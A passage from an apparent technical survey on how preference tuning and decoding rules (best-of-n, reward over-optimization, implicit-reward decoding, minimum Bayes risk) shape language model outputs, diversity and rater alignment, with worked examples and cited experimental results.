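| Vague | 0% | 30% | 0 | 17% | under 0.01% |

The gentle comment has the highest reward, although a majority of raters ranked the blunt one first. Even at β = 1, samples don't reproduce the raters' first choices, and 17% of the samples are the vague comment, which no rater ranked first. If raters had never seen the vague comment, the blunt one would have had the highest reward.

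*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, describes this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can fail to select an option that beats every other one head to head. It also cites Dai and Fleisig's warning that the analogy with voting is imperfect, because an election has a fixed list of candidates while a language model has a vast range of outputs that changes during training.

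The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 40% group claimed to like the vague comment better than the gentle one, the blunt comment would come first.

Votes also don't measure how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students lose information they need to afford college. No method can reliably recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

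Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of pooling votes in HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others chose the less harmful one. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness votes, one on the harmlessness votes and one on both, then used each to score pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, the harmlessness model in 3.7%, and the combined model in 25.1%.

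Their alternative, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each response. A wide range can reveal disagreement that a single score hides. When they ranked responses by the bottom 1% of the range instead of the average, one version favoured harmful responses 13.4% of the time, down from 32.1%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. Ranking this way favours responses that few raters would strongly dislike, rather than reproducing the spread of opinion.

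### Raters' taste for familiar text

Preference data may also narrow a model's output when responses are equally good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour familiar, predictable text, which they call typicality bias. They model the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \lambda \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

plus noise, where r_true is the response's real quality and λ is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the formula for the ideal tuned model gives

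$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\lambda/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Tuning would preserve the reference model's odds between two equally good responses if there were no bias, but the bias raises those odds to a power greater than 1, as power sampling does. For example, if the reference model splits 60/40 between two equally good jokes, then at λ = 0.57 and β = 0.1 the exponent is 6.7, and the split after tuning is 94/6 in favor of the more familiar joke.

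Zhang and colleagues estimated λ from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses whose correctness ratings matched and tested whether the response that was more probable under an untuned model also got a higher helpfulness rating. Their estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the untuned model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

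This is good evidence of a link between familiarity and ratings, but weaker evidence of a bias. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may be both more probable and more helpful. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the estimate uses the average log-probability per token while the formula uses the total. For a 100-token response, the average is a hundredth of the total, so if the coefficient carries over directly, the exponent at β = 0.1 is about 1.06 rather than 6.7.

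Zhang and colleagues also measured the diversity of poems from the Tulu 3 70B models, using the average difference in meaning between samples. Diversity fell from 45.4% in the untuned model to 20.8% after training on demonstrations and 10.8% after DPO. The larger drop came before any training on preferences, so typicality bias in preference data can't explain that drop.

Their remedy, verbalized sampling, asks the model for several responses with a probability for each. This kept poem diversity at about 30% after DPO. Human raters also found the results more varied, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

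| Task | One response per request | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, most of the gain comes from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) similarly reports that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers in a list, and sometimes worse.

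These experiments show that tuned models can still produce responses that ordinary sampling rarely returns, but not that the recovered variety matches raters' preferences. For instance, when Zhang and colleagues asked models to name US states, they compared how often each state appeared in the answers with its frequency in a collection of web text.

### Narrowing by the objective and by training

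The objective itself causes the narrowing in the 60/40 example, so even perfect training at β = 0.1 would produce it. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves a general version for problem-solving strategies. When the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to β, the ideal model uses that strategy almost exclusively. The theorem requires one strategy to be clearly best, so it doesn't cover ties.

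Tied responses keep their reference odds at the optimum, but training can still drive them apart. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* analyses a model that learns to maximize average reward, without a KL penalty. For outcomes i and j with probabilities p_i and p_j,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j,$$

where a is the outcome's advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's current average. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 and earn a reward of 1, while wrong answers earn nothing. The average reward is 0.5, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5. The right-hand side is 0.15 − 0.10, and the more common answer pulls ahead. As it becomes more common, training reinforces it more often.

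The paper calls the resulting collapse inevitable, which is too strong. As wrong answers disappear, the average reward approaches 1 and the advantages shrink, so the drift slows. If every answer earned the same reward, the drift would never start. A KL penalty also changes the target of training. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) reports a simulation in which two separate groups of actions earned the same reward. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares the rewards of several samples, kept both groups with any KL penalty above zero.

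In the same simulation, self-distillation kept only one group at every penalty strength. This method trains a model to imitate the predictions it makes after seeing a correct solution. Common solutions appear more often as examples, which makes responses that resemble them more likely, so even the ideal model can be narrower than the reference model.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured the narrowing on problems with several correct solutions, using programs that check each answer and identify which solution it is. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three reinforcement learning methods in five domains, and the chance that two correct responses used different solutions fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. In the Python domain, the model had solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, but as few as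 22 afterwards. d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute the loss to training dynamics, since the reward makes no distinction between correct solutions. Storing one example of each solution found and training on all of them equally improved both accuracy and variety.

These four studies use rewards that a program can compute, not raters' votes. The same feedback loop could occur in RLHF, which also trains a model on its own samples. Ordinary DPO lacks this loop because it trains on a fixed set of pairs.

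*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes to fix this collapse by dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, which gives a stable point where probabilities are proportional to rewards. If the rewards were vote shares of 0.6 and 0.4, the model would sample the two styles 60% and 40% of the time. Bradley-Terry rewards would not work directly, because they can be negative and only their differences have meaning.

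### Diversity lost at each stage of training

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed three versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, across 15 tasks. The Think version learned from the written reasoning of two other models, Instruct from a broader mix of sources, and RL-Zero only from reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The table shows changes in diversity, measured as the average difference in meaning between samples, as a percentage of the untuned model's diversity.

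| Version | Demonstrations | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

Reinforcement learning alone removed little diversity, even though Olmo's version has no KL penalty, so the feedback loop can't be the main cause here. Its effect was larger on some tasks, such as school mathematics, where it reduced Instruct's diversity by 37% of the untuned model's level. DPO's small effect on Think doesn't show that DPO is harmless, because Think had little diversity left to lose.

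Some of the loss in diversity came from removing wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct responses, 83% of the drop remained on a test of following format instructions, but only 38% remained on MBPP's programming tasks. That explanation doesn't apply to contested questions, where different answers can all be legitimate. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and disputed topics, Think lost 78% of its diversity.

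### When to sample

Sampling doesn't raise the chance that a reader gets the style they prefer, even when the samples match raters' preferences perfectly. If 60% of readers prefer style A and 40% prefer style B, always returning A satisfies 60% of them, while sampling satisfies 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. But with sampling, readers who prefer B have a 40% chance of getting it instead of none.

That tradeoff may be worthwhile for matters of taste or politics, especially if the same people use the system repeatedly. But if the system can show two responses, offering one in each style is better than drawing two at random, which would include a reader's preferred style 76% of the time. The system could also ask which style the reader wants.

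When a question has one right answer, matching the spread of raters' preferences only reproduces their mistakes. Sharpening at low β then helps if most raters are right and hurts if they are wrong.

Sampling seems most appropriate when the outputs are meant to represent a population, as in a simulated survey, but current models do this badly. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and it chose A in all 200 calls. They measured such errors by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions equal. Across five similar tasks, OLMo 2's average distance rose from 0.24 in the untuned model to 0.32 after training on demonstrations, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning.

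Jang and colleagues then used GPT-4o to predict the answers to 100 opinion-poll questions. When it answered as 100 different people described in the prompts, the distance from the real results averaged 0.46. When a single prompt asked for the percentage who would choose each answer, the distance was 0.22. Asking the model for percentages therefore gave a more accurate estimate of how the population divided than sampling answers from it.

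## Choosing by reward: best-of-n and implicit-reward decoding

A preference-tuned model's samples differ in quality. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n independent responses to a prompt, a reward model scores each of them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The language model's probabilities determine which candidates appear but are not used to choose among them.

### Which responses best-of-n returns

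Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the probability that best-of-n returns a given response y. Let F(y) be the chance that a single sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses have the same score, the probability is

$$\pi_n(y \mid x) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

The first term is the chance that none of the n samples beats y. The second term removes the cases where y is not among the samples.

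Since F(y) − F⁻(y) = π(y | x), the probability of y under the sampled model, best-of-n can make a response at most n times as probable as it was under that model. A type of response with a 1% chance appears among 16 samples only 15% of the time, so best-of-16 usually cannot pick it. For the same reason, best-of-n rarely selects improbable degenerate outputs. An empty response with a probability of 1 in 400,000, typical of Guanaco, would appear in about one set of 16 in 25,000, and would then have to outscore 15 ordinary responses.

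The limit on how far best-of-n moves away from the sampled model is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi) \;\le\; \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is 1.84 nats at n = 16 and 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. Many papers treated this formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when samples hardly ever repeat, as with long chat replies. It is too high when the best response is already fairly probable. In the example of a pet for a small flat, a very large n always returns "A hamster", which has a probability of 0.21 under the reference model. The divergence therefore never exceeds log(1/0.21), or 1.56 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

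### How close best-of-n comes to ideal tuning

Preference tuning and best-of-n can both start from the reference model and raise the reward. The table applies both methods to the pet example, with β chosen so that the ideal tuned model diverges from the reference model about as far as best-of-4 does.

| Response | Reward | One sample | Best of 4 | Ideal tuning, β = 0.25 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
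| Fish | 0 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.02 | under 0.01 |
| A cat | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| A hamster | 1.0 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| A budgie | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.05 | under 0.01 |
| Fish perhaps | −1.0 | 0.04 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| *Average reward* | | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| *KL divergence* | | 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1.45 |

Best-of-4 gets almost the highest average reward possible at its divergence. It falls slightly short because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. It would favour the hamster over the cat just as strongly if the reward gap were ten times larger, whereas ideal tuning takes the size of the gap into account. A variant called soft best-of-n also uses the size of the gap, by picking one of the n samples at random with weights e^(r/β). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives bounds on how quickly this variant approaches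 the ideal tuned model as n grows.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate the highest average reward that any method can reach at a given divergence. The gain over the reference model is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] = \beta\,\big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \| \pi^*)\big).$$

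This follows from the formula for the ideal tuned model, in which log(π*/π_ref) equals r/β − log Z. Averaging this over the tuned model's samples gives the first divergence, and averaging it over the reference model's samples gives the negative of the second. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels log Z. In the table's example, the divergences are 0.59 and 1.23, and the gain of 0.46 is a quarter of their sum.

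The result holds for any prompt, reward and language model. The gain also equals the covariance between the reward and e^(r/β)/Z over the reference model's samples, so researchers can estimate the limit before training anything.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues did so for a 1-billion-parameter model that summarizes Reddit posts and a 7-billion-parameter model that answers prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. They then ran best-of-n with n from 1 to 10,000, and trained the same models with two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. Best-of-n was on or near the limit at every divergence, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it even after an extensive search for good training settings.

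The theorem gives the limit, but the evidence that best-of-n comes close to it is experimental and covers two models and two tasks. At large n, some of the agreement is automatic, because the limit is estimated from 10,000 samples per prompt and the estimate can't exceed the best of them. The experiment also measured success with the same reward it used to select outputs.

Still, if trained models fall this far short of ideal tuning, some of their samples should have higher rewards than their usual responses. Best-of-n can find those samples, but it takes n times as much compute as generating a single response, so some developers train models to imitate its output.

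### Gains on models that are already tuned

If a reward model scores some of a tuned model's samples much higher than the model's greedy response, the greedy response doesn't fully reflect the learned preferences. A small gap would be compatible with ideal tuning, because the ideal tuned model's probabilities also depend on the reference model.

The reward model that selects the best of n samples can't also be used to evaluate the result, because its scores would give best-of-n a high win rate even if the samples were almost equally good. If there are no ties, each of n + 1 samples is equally likely to score highest, so the best of n beats one further sample with probability n/(n + 1), which is 94% for n = 16.

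Berdoz and colleagues used one reward model to select outputs and a stronger one, the "oracle", to grade them. They used a small share of each preference dataset to tune a model with DPO and to train the selecting reward model. The table gives average oracle scores for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on six datasets and for two public OLMo 2 models that their developers tuned on a large mixture of preference data. Scales differ between rows.

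| Dataset or model | Greedy, before DPO | Greedy, after DPO | Best of 2, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| Argilla | 1.72 | 2.55 | 3.16 |
| OpenRLHF mixture | 3.89 | 4.93 | 5.60 |
| HH-RLHF | −1.13 | −1.08 | −0.91 |
| Skywork | 13.25 | 13.64 | 14.15 |
| Nectar | 1.17 | 2.12 | 2.64 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.51 | 3.27 | 3.44 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5.02 | 6.87 | 6.94 |

For the Llama model, choosing between two samples added at least half as much reward as DPO had, and three times as much on HH-RLHF. For the OLMo models, it added less than a tenth as much as DPO had. The Llama model was tuned on little data using adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to a model and trained while the original ones stay fixed. More thorough tuning apparently puts more of the learned preferences into the greedy response.

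Human ratings of best-of-2 did not match the oracle's scores. In a study with 40 raters and a 3-billion-parameter model tuned on Skywork, best-of-2 had the lowest human rating of five methods, at 1416 Elo points, compared with 1524 for greedy decoding. The oracle scored best-of-2 higher, at 9.04 compared with 8.45 for greedy decoding. The study collected 502 judgments across all the methods, so each comparison is imprecise, but the result is a reason not to treat a higher reward as proof of a better response. Best-of-2 also chooses between two random samples, and both may be worse than the greedy response.

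Gains on questions with checkable answers are more convincing. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, drew 8,192 responses per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model already trained with DPO. Selecting with each of the two strongest of four reward models raised accuracy over single samples by 12% and 13% on GSM8K's school mathematics, 25% and 16% on multiple-choice MMLU questions in mathematics and chemistry, and 42% and 22% on the harder MATH problems. Greedy decoding would probably have captured some of this gain, as it usually beats sampling on mathematics.

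Even when most samples are wrong, a small set of them often includes a right answer, though it still has to be recognized. In the karate problem that Song and colleagues describe, 89% of Qwen2's samples were wrong, but a set of 16 would include the right answer about 85% of the time. They also report that best-of-n could lift chat models of about 7 billion parameters past GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model.

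### When more samples make the result worse

Selecting from more samples also makes over-optimization more likely. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they selected responses with a proxy and checked the gold scores of those responses.

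As n grew, the gold score rose at first and then fell, even though the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

where a and b are constants for a given reward model. The score peaks at d = a/2b. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it with n up to 60,000. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, for example, the peak would come at about 1,400 samples.

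Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak gold score. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. When the team sampled from a larger language model, selection raised the gold score less, but the score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Reinforcement learning also over-optimized, though its KL divergence from the original model was much larger for a given change in reward. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how much two methods have optimized against a reward model. When Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning and best-of-n at equal proxy scores, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher gold score before that score declined.

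Random error alone can't explain the decline. Suppose true quality and the reward model's error both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 samples then scores about 2.5 points above average, but its true quality is only about 1.25 points above average. The real gain is half the apparent gain, but it keeps growing with n.

Drawing more samples makes the chosen response worse only if the reward model's errors are worst among the highest-scoring responses. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a feature that raters dislike but that always earns it the top score from the reward model. Best-of-n picks such a response 1.6% of the time with 16 samples, 63% of the time with 1,000, and almost always with 10,000.

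### How many comparisons a larger n needs

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much selection a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model, response qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, p the share of all responses that suit a given prompt, and K the allowed divergence, then the average gain is at most

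$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

At K = 1.84, the divergence limit for best-of-16, this is 1.92σ. Best-of-16 with a perfect reward model gains about 1.77σ.

When data is the limiting factor, doubling the gain requires raising the number of relevant comparisons to roughly its fourth power. The formula also implies that n should grow no faster than the number of relevant comparisons, because past that point the data can't support any further gain.

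The model assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside the compared pair, whereas real reward models generalize. The predicted shape still held in practice. Aouad and colleagues drew up to 8,192 responses per prompt from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a recent chat model, and varied the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. With their smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. They found the same pattern when they replaced best-of-n with an approximation of the ideal tuned model.

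### A rule that limits the damage

Huang and colleagues compare best-of-n with a better policy that produces high-quality responses. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, the true reward lost by using best-of-n is at most

$$\frac{R\,C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n},$$

where R is the highest possible reward and ε is the reward model's typical error on the sampled model's responses. C measures how much more probable the better policy makes its responses than the sampled model does. The first term falls with n because more samples are more likely to include a good response. The second rises because more samples give errors more chances to win.

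If R is 1, C is 10 and ε is 0.01, the total is 0.2 at n = 100 but about 1 at n = 10,000. No choice of n brings it near the best achievable loss, about ε√C, or 0.03. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss itself grows with n.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, selects a response at random, with a probability proportional to

$$\max\{0,\ \hat r(x,y) - \lambda\},$$

where r̂ is the reward model's score and λ is a threshold computed from the samples and a setting for caution. Suppose five samples score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the caution setting puts the threshold at 0. Best-of-5 would always return the response that scored 10, whereas the new rule returns it half the time. If that score is an error, the damage is smaller. The rule also caps how many times more probable any response can become, and the cap doesn't rise with n.

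The table gives the change in Phi-3-Mini's accuracy with the two weakest reward models, relative to single samples.

| Questions | Reward model | Best of 8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GSM8K | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| MMLU | OASST | −5.6% | −0.7% |
| MMLU | Gemma | +7.6% | +14.3% |
| MATH | OASST | +3.3% | +3.4% |
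| MATH | Gemma | +15.4% | +18.4% |

The margins of error are about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 to 6 points on the other tests, so only the first row shows a clear difference. With the two stronger reward models, the methods scored roughly the same. The comparison also favours the new rule, because Huang and colleagues chose the best caution setting for it but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note that best-of-n with a well-chosen n usually achieved higher accuracy or used less compute in those experiments. They attribute the conflict between theory and practice to how error is measured. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten changes its numerical error but not which response best-of-n picks. They instead count how often the reward model misorders two ordinary samples, and judge the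 chosen response by its win rate. Under these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal.

In their analysis, setting n too high still causes over-optimization. They propose a variant that penalizes favouring responses the sampled model rarely produces, and prove that its performance doesn't decline as n grows.

Averaging several reward models is another remedy. In an ideal tuned model, a small β magnifies errors in the reward as much as real differences in quality. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging m reward models shrinks the resulting loss in proportion to 1/√m if the models' errors average out to zero. A bias that all the models share, such as a preference for long answers, would remain.

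### Decoding by implicit reward

A DPO model can also guide its own decoding, with its implicit reward in place of a separate reward model. Alignment-aware decoding, the method that Berdoz and colleagues propose, does this one token at a time:

1. Both models compute their probabilities for the next token.
2. The decoder discards every token whose probability under the tuned model is less than a tenth of the leading token's.
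3. Among the remaining tokens, it picks the one with the highest ratio of tuned to reference probability.

In the pet example at β = 1, greedy decoding of the ideal tuned model gives "A cat", because after "A" the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.42 and "hamster" 0.41. But tuning raised "hamster" from 0.35, a ratio of 1.16, and "cat" only from 0.40, a ratio of 1.05. Alignment-aware decoding returns "A hamster", the raters' favourite, because dividing by the reference probability removes the advantage "cat" had before tuning.

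The filter in the second step guards against errors in the ratio. If tuning happened to raise a nonsense token's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, its ratio would be 1,000, and an unfiltered decoder would choose it. In tests on three datasets, the method worked best when the cutoff was between a tenth and a fifth of the top token's probability.

Like beam search, this method can miss the highest-reward response. In the example of 40 yes-or-no choices, it would also start with "yes".

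The next table shows how results depend on the kind of tuning. Each cell gives the average oracle score for greedy decoding, best-of-2 and alignment-aware decoding, in that order. The DPO models have 3 billion parameters.

| Tuning of the Llama model | Argilla | Nectar | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with adapters | 2.48 / 3.02 / 5.64 | 1.45 / 2.15 / 3.63 | 8.45 / 9.04 / 13.71 |
| DPO on all parameters | 3.64 / 4.06 / 5.25 | 2.46 / 2.90 / 3.45 | 11.50 / 11.71 / 13.40 |
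| PPO | 2.09 / 2.51 / 4.46 | 1.79 / 2.35 / 2.68 | 7.22 / 10.40 / 3.02 |

Alignment-aware decoding did best in both DPO rows, by a wider margin when DPO had trained only adapters. The lightly tuned models had evidently learned preferences that didn't show in their greedy outputs. With PPO the results were mixed, and on Skywork the method did much worse than greedy decoding. Berdoz and colleagues explain that PPO optimizes the model against a separate reward model, so it doesn't preserve the relationship between the two sets of probabilities that the method relies on.

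The method runs two models for each token, so it takes about as much computation as best-of-2. With the adapter-tuned models, best-of-n matched it on Skywork at n = 4, using about twice the computation. On Argilla and Nectar, best-of-n did not match it even with 50 samples. In some of these runs, the oracle both chose and graded the responses, which favours best-of-n.

GPT-4 Turbo, as the judge on AlpacaEval, preferred alignment-aware decoding to greedy decoding 71.5% of the time for OLMo 2 7B and 75.2% for the 13B model. Length may explain some of this preference. In one published example, best-of-2 answers a request to categorize a thermostat with a single word, while alignment-aware decoding writes a full explanation. Human raters also preferred alignment-aware decoding to greedy decoding, but less often, at 58.7% of the time for the model tuned on Skywork.

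In theory, the β used in training should affect alignment-aware decoding less than it affects greedy decoding, because in an ideal tuned model β changes the size of the log-ratios but not the order in which they rank complete responses. Berdoz and colleagues tried six values from 0.05 to 5 on Argilla. Larger values lowered the scores of every decoding method, but alignment-aware decoding lost the least.

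An implicit reward can also be over-optimized. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that as DPO and similar methods move a model further from its reference, its win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rise and then fall, the same curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Alignment-aware decoding optimizes the same learned preferences further, with only the token filter to keep its output plausible.

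## Choosing by consensus: minimum Bayes risk decoding and majority voting

Best-of-n depends on a reward model that can tell a good response from a bad one. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding instead compares the samples with each other and returns the one that agrees best with the rest. Kumar and Byrne proposed it for statistical machine translation in the early 2000s, and Eikema and Aziz later argued for using it with neural translation models.

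### The MBR rule and its link to the mode

MBR decoding needs a utility u(y, y′), which measures how good response y would be if y′ were the right answer. The rule returns the response with the highest average utility over everything the model might write:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\; \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[u(y, y')\big].$$

No program can compute that average exactly, so in practice the decoder draws n samples and uses them both as candidates and as stand-ins for the right answer:

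$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_n\}}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} u(y, y_j).$$

If the utility is 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, the expected utility of y is π(y | x), the probability that the model writes exactly y, so the rule returns the mode. Aboulalaâ concludes that maximizing probability is the wrong objective for text, because an exact-match utility gives no credit to a response that differs by one comma. Exact matching also can't rank candidates when the expected utility is estimated from samples that are all different, because they all tie. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* that even a large set of samples will probably contain a given long string only once.

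A graded utility avoids both problems. Suppose 3 of 10 samples are identical refusals and the other 7 are different wordings of one answer. Any two wordings have a similarity of 0.8, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the refusal.

| Candidate | Exact matches | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal | 3 of 10 | (3 × 1 + 7 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.37 |
| Any wording of the answer | 1 of 10 | (1 + 6 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.61 |

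The refusal is the most frequent string, but MBR returns a wording of the answer. The refusal still has some advantage from its fixed wording, because its copies match each other perfectly, while different wordings of the answer have a similarity of only 0.8. With a very large number of samples, MBR would return the refusal once it made up about 44% of them.

This rule is very unlikely to select a rare degenerate output. As with best-of-n, the output would first have to appear among the samples. Even then, its expected utility would be little more than its average similarity to real answers, which is low.

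### Greedy decoding, beam search, best-of-n and MBR on chat models

In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu and colleagues compared the main decoding rules on five preference-tuned models, the chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. For best-of-n and MBR, they drew 30 samples per prompt at a temperature of 0.3.

Their main utility was Prometheus 2 7B, a language model trained to grade responses from 1 to 5. It graded each sample alone in best-of-n, while in MBR it graded each sample using the other samples as reference answers, and the decoder averaged the grades. They also tried three utilities that don't involve a judge: ROUGE, which counts shared words; BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context; and the similarity of embeddings, which represent a whole text as one vector.

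The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval against GPT-4's answers. The last column gives the average change in MT-Bench score. GPT-4o judged the answers on both benchmarks.

| Decoding rule | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Average change | MT-Bench change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 14.4 | 19.0 | 22.8 | 34.4 | 42.7 | | |
| Beam search, k = 10 | 14.8 | 18.2 | 21.5 | 33.9 | 42.4 | −0.5 | −0.09 |
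| Longest of 30 | 10.5 | 15.2 | 19.8 | 29.8 | 40.4 | −3.5 | −0.04 |
| Best of 30, Prometheus | 16.4 | 20.8 | 25.0 | 35.5 | 44.3 | +1.7 | +0.13 |
| MBR, ROUGE | 16.2 | 20.0 | 24.7 | 35.4 | 43.7 | +1.3 | +0.11 |
| MBR, BERTScore | 16.2 | 20.5 | 24.4 | 35.7 | 44.0 | +1.5 | +0.08 |
| MBR, embeddings | 12.1 | 16.6 | 22.2 | 32.5 | 42.8 | −1.4 | +0.03 |
| MBR, Prometheus | 17.7 | 23.4 | 26.2 | 37.9 | 46.0 | +3.6 | +0.28 |

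MBR with Prometheus scored highest for every model on both benchmarks. Its average gain on AlpacaEval was nearly as large as the 3.8-point gap between Llama 2 13B and Llama 2 70B under greedy decoding. Searching for more probable text slightly lowered the average score on both benchmarks.

Length doesn't explain the gain. MBR with Prometheus chose slightly longer responses than greedy decoding, but always choosing the longest sample lowered the score by 3.5 points. The embedding utility also favoured long responses. Wu and colleagues suggest that embeddings separate texts by broad topic and miss the finer differences between 30 answers to one question.

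With Llama 2 70B, the win rate stopped rising at about 20 samples. It rose with temperature up to about 1, then fell quickly as the samples got worse. It improved on most types of question, with larger gains for writing and recommendations than for mathematics and code.

Greedy decoding is a rather weak baseline on AlpacaEval. Wu and colleagues also tried single samples from Llama 2 7B and 70B under eight settings that discard improbable tokens, and all eight beat greedy decoding on average, by 0.4 to 1.5 points. On the same two models, MBR gained 1.9 points with ROUGE, which measures word overlap, and 3.4 with Prometheus. One well-tuned sample therefore achieves much of the gain from MBR with ROUGE while generating a thirtieth as much text.

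Human judgments point the same way as GPT-4o's, but there are few of them. Four volunteers compared outputs from Llama 2 70B on 60 AlpacaEval prompts for each pair of methods.

| Comparison | Preferred the first | No preference | Preferred greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBR with Prometheus against greedy | 30.0% | 53.3% | 16.7% |
| Best of 30 with Prometheus against greedy | 21.7% | 60.0% | 18.3% |

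That is 18 wins and 10 losses for MBR. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur almost one time in five. The volunteers saw no difference in more than half of the pairs, which suggests that readers would often miss the change of decoding rule.

### How much the judge contributes

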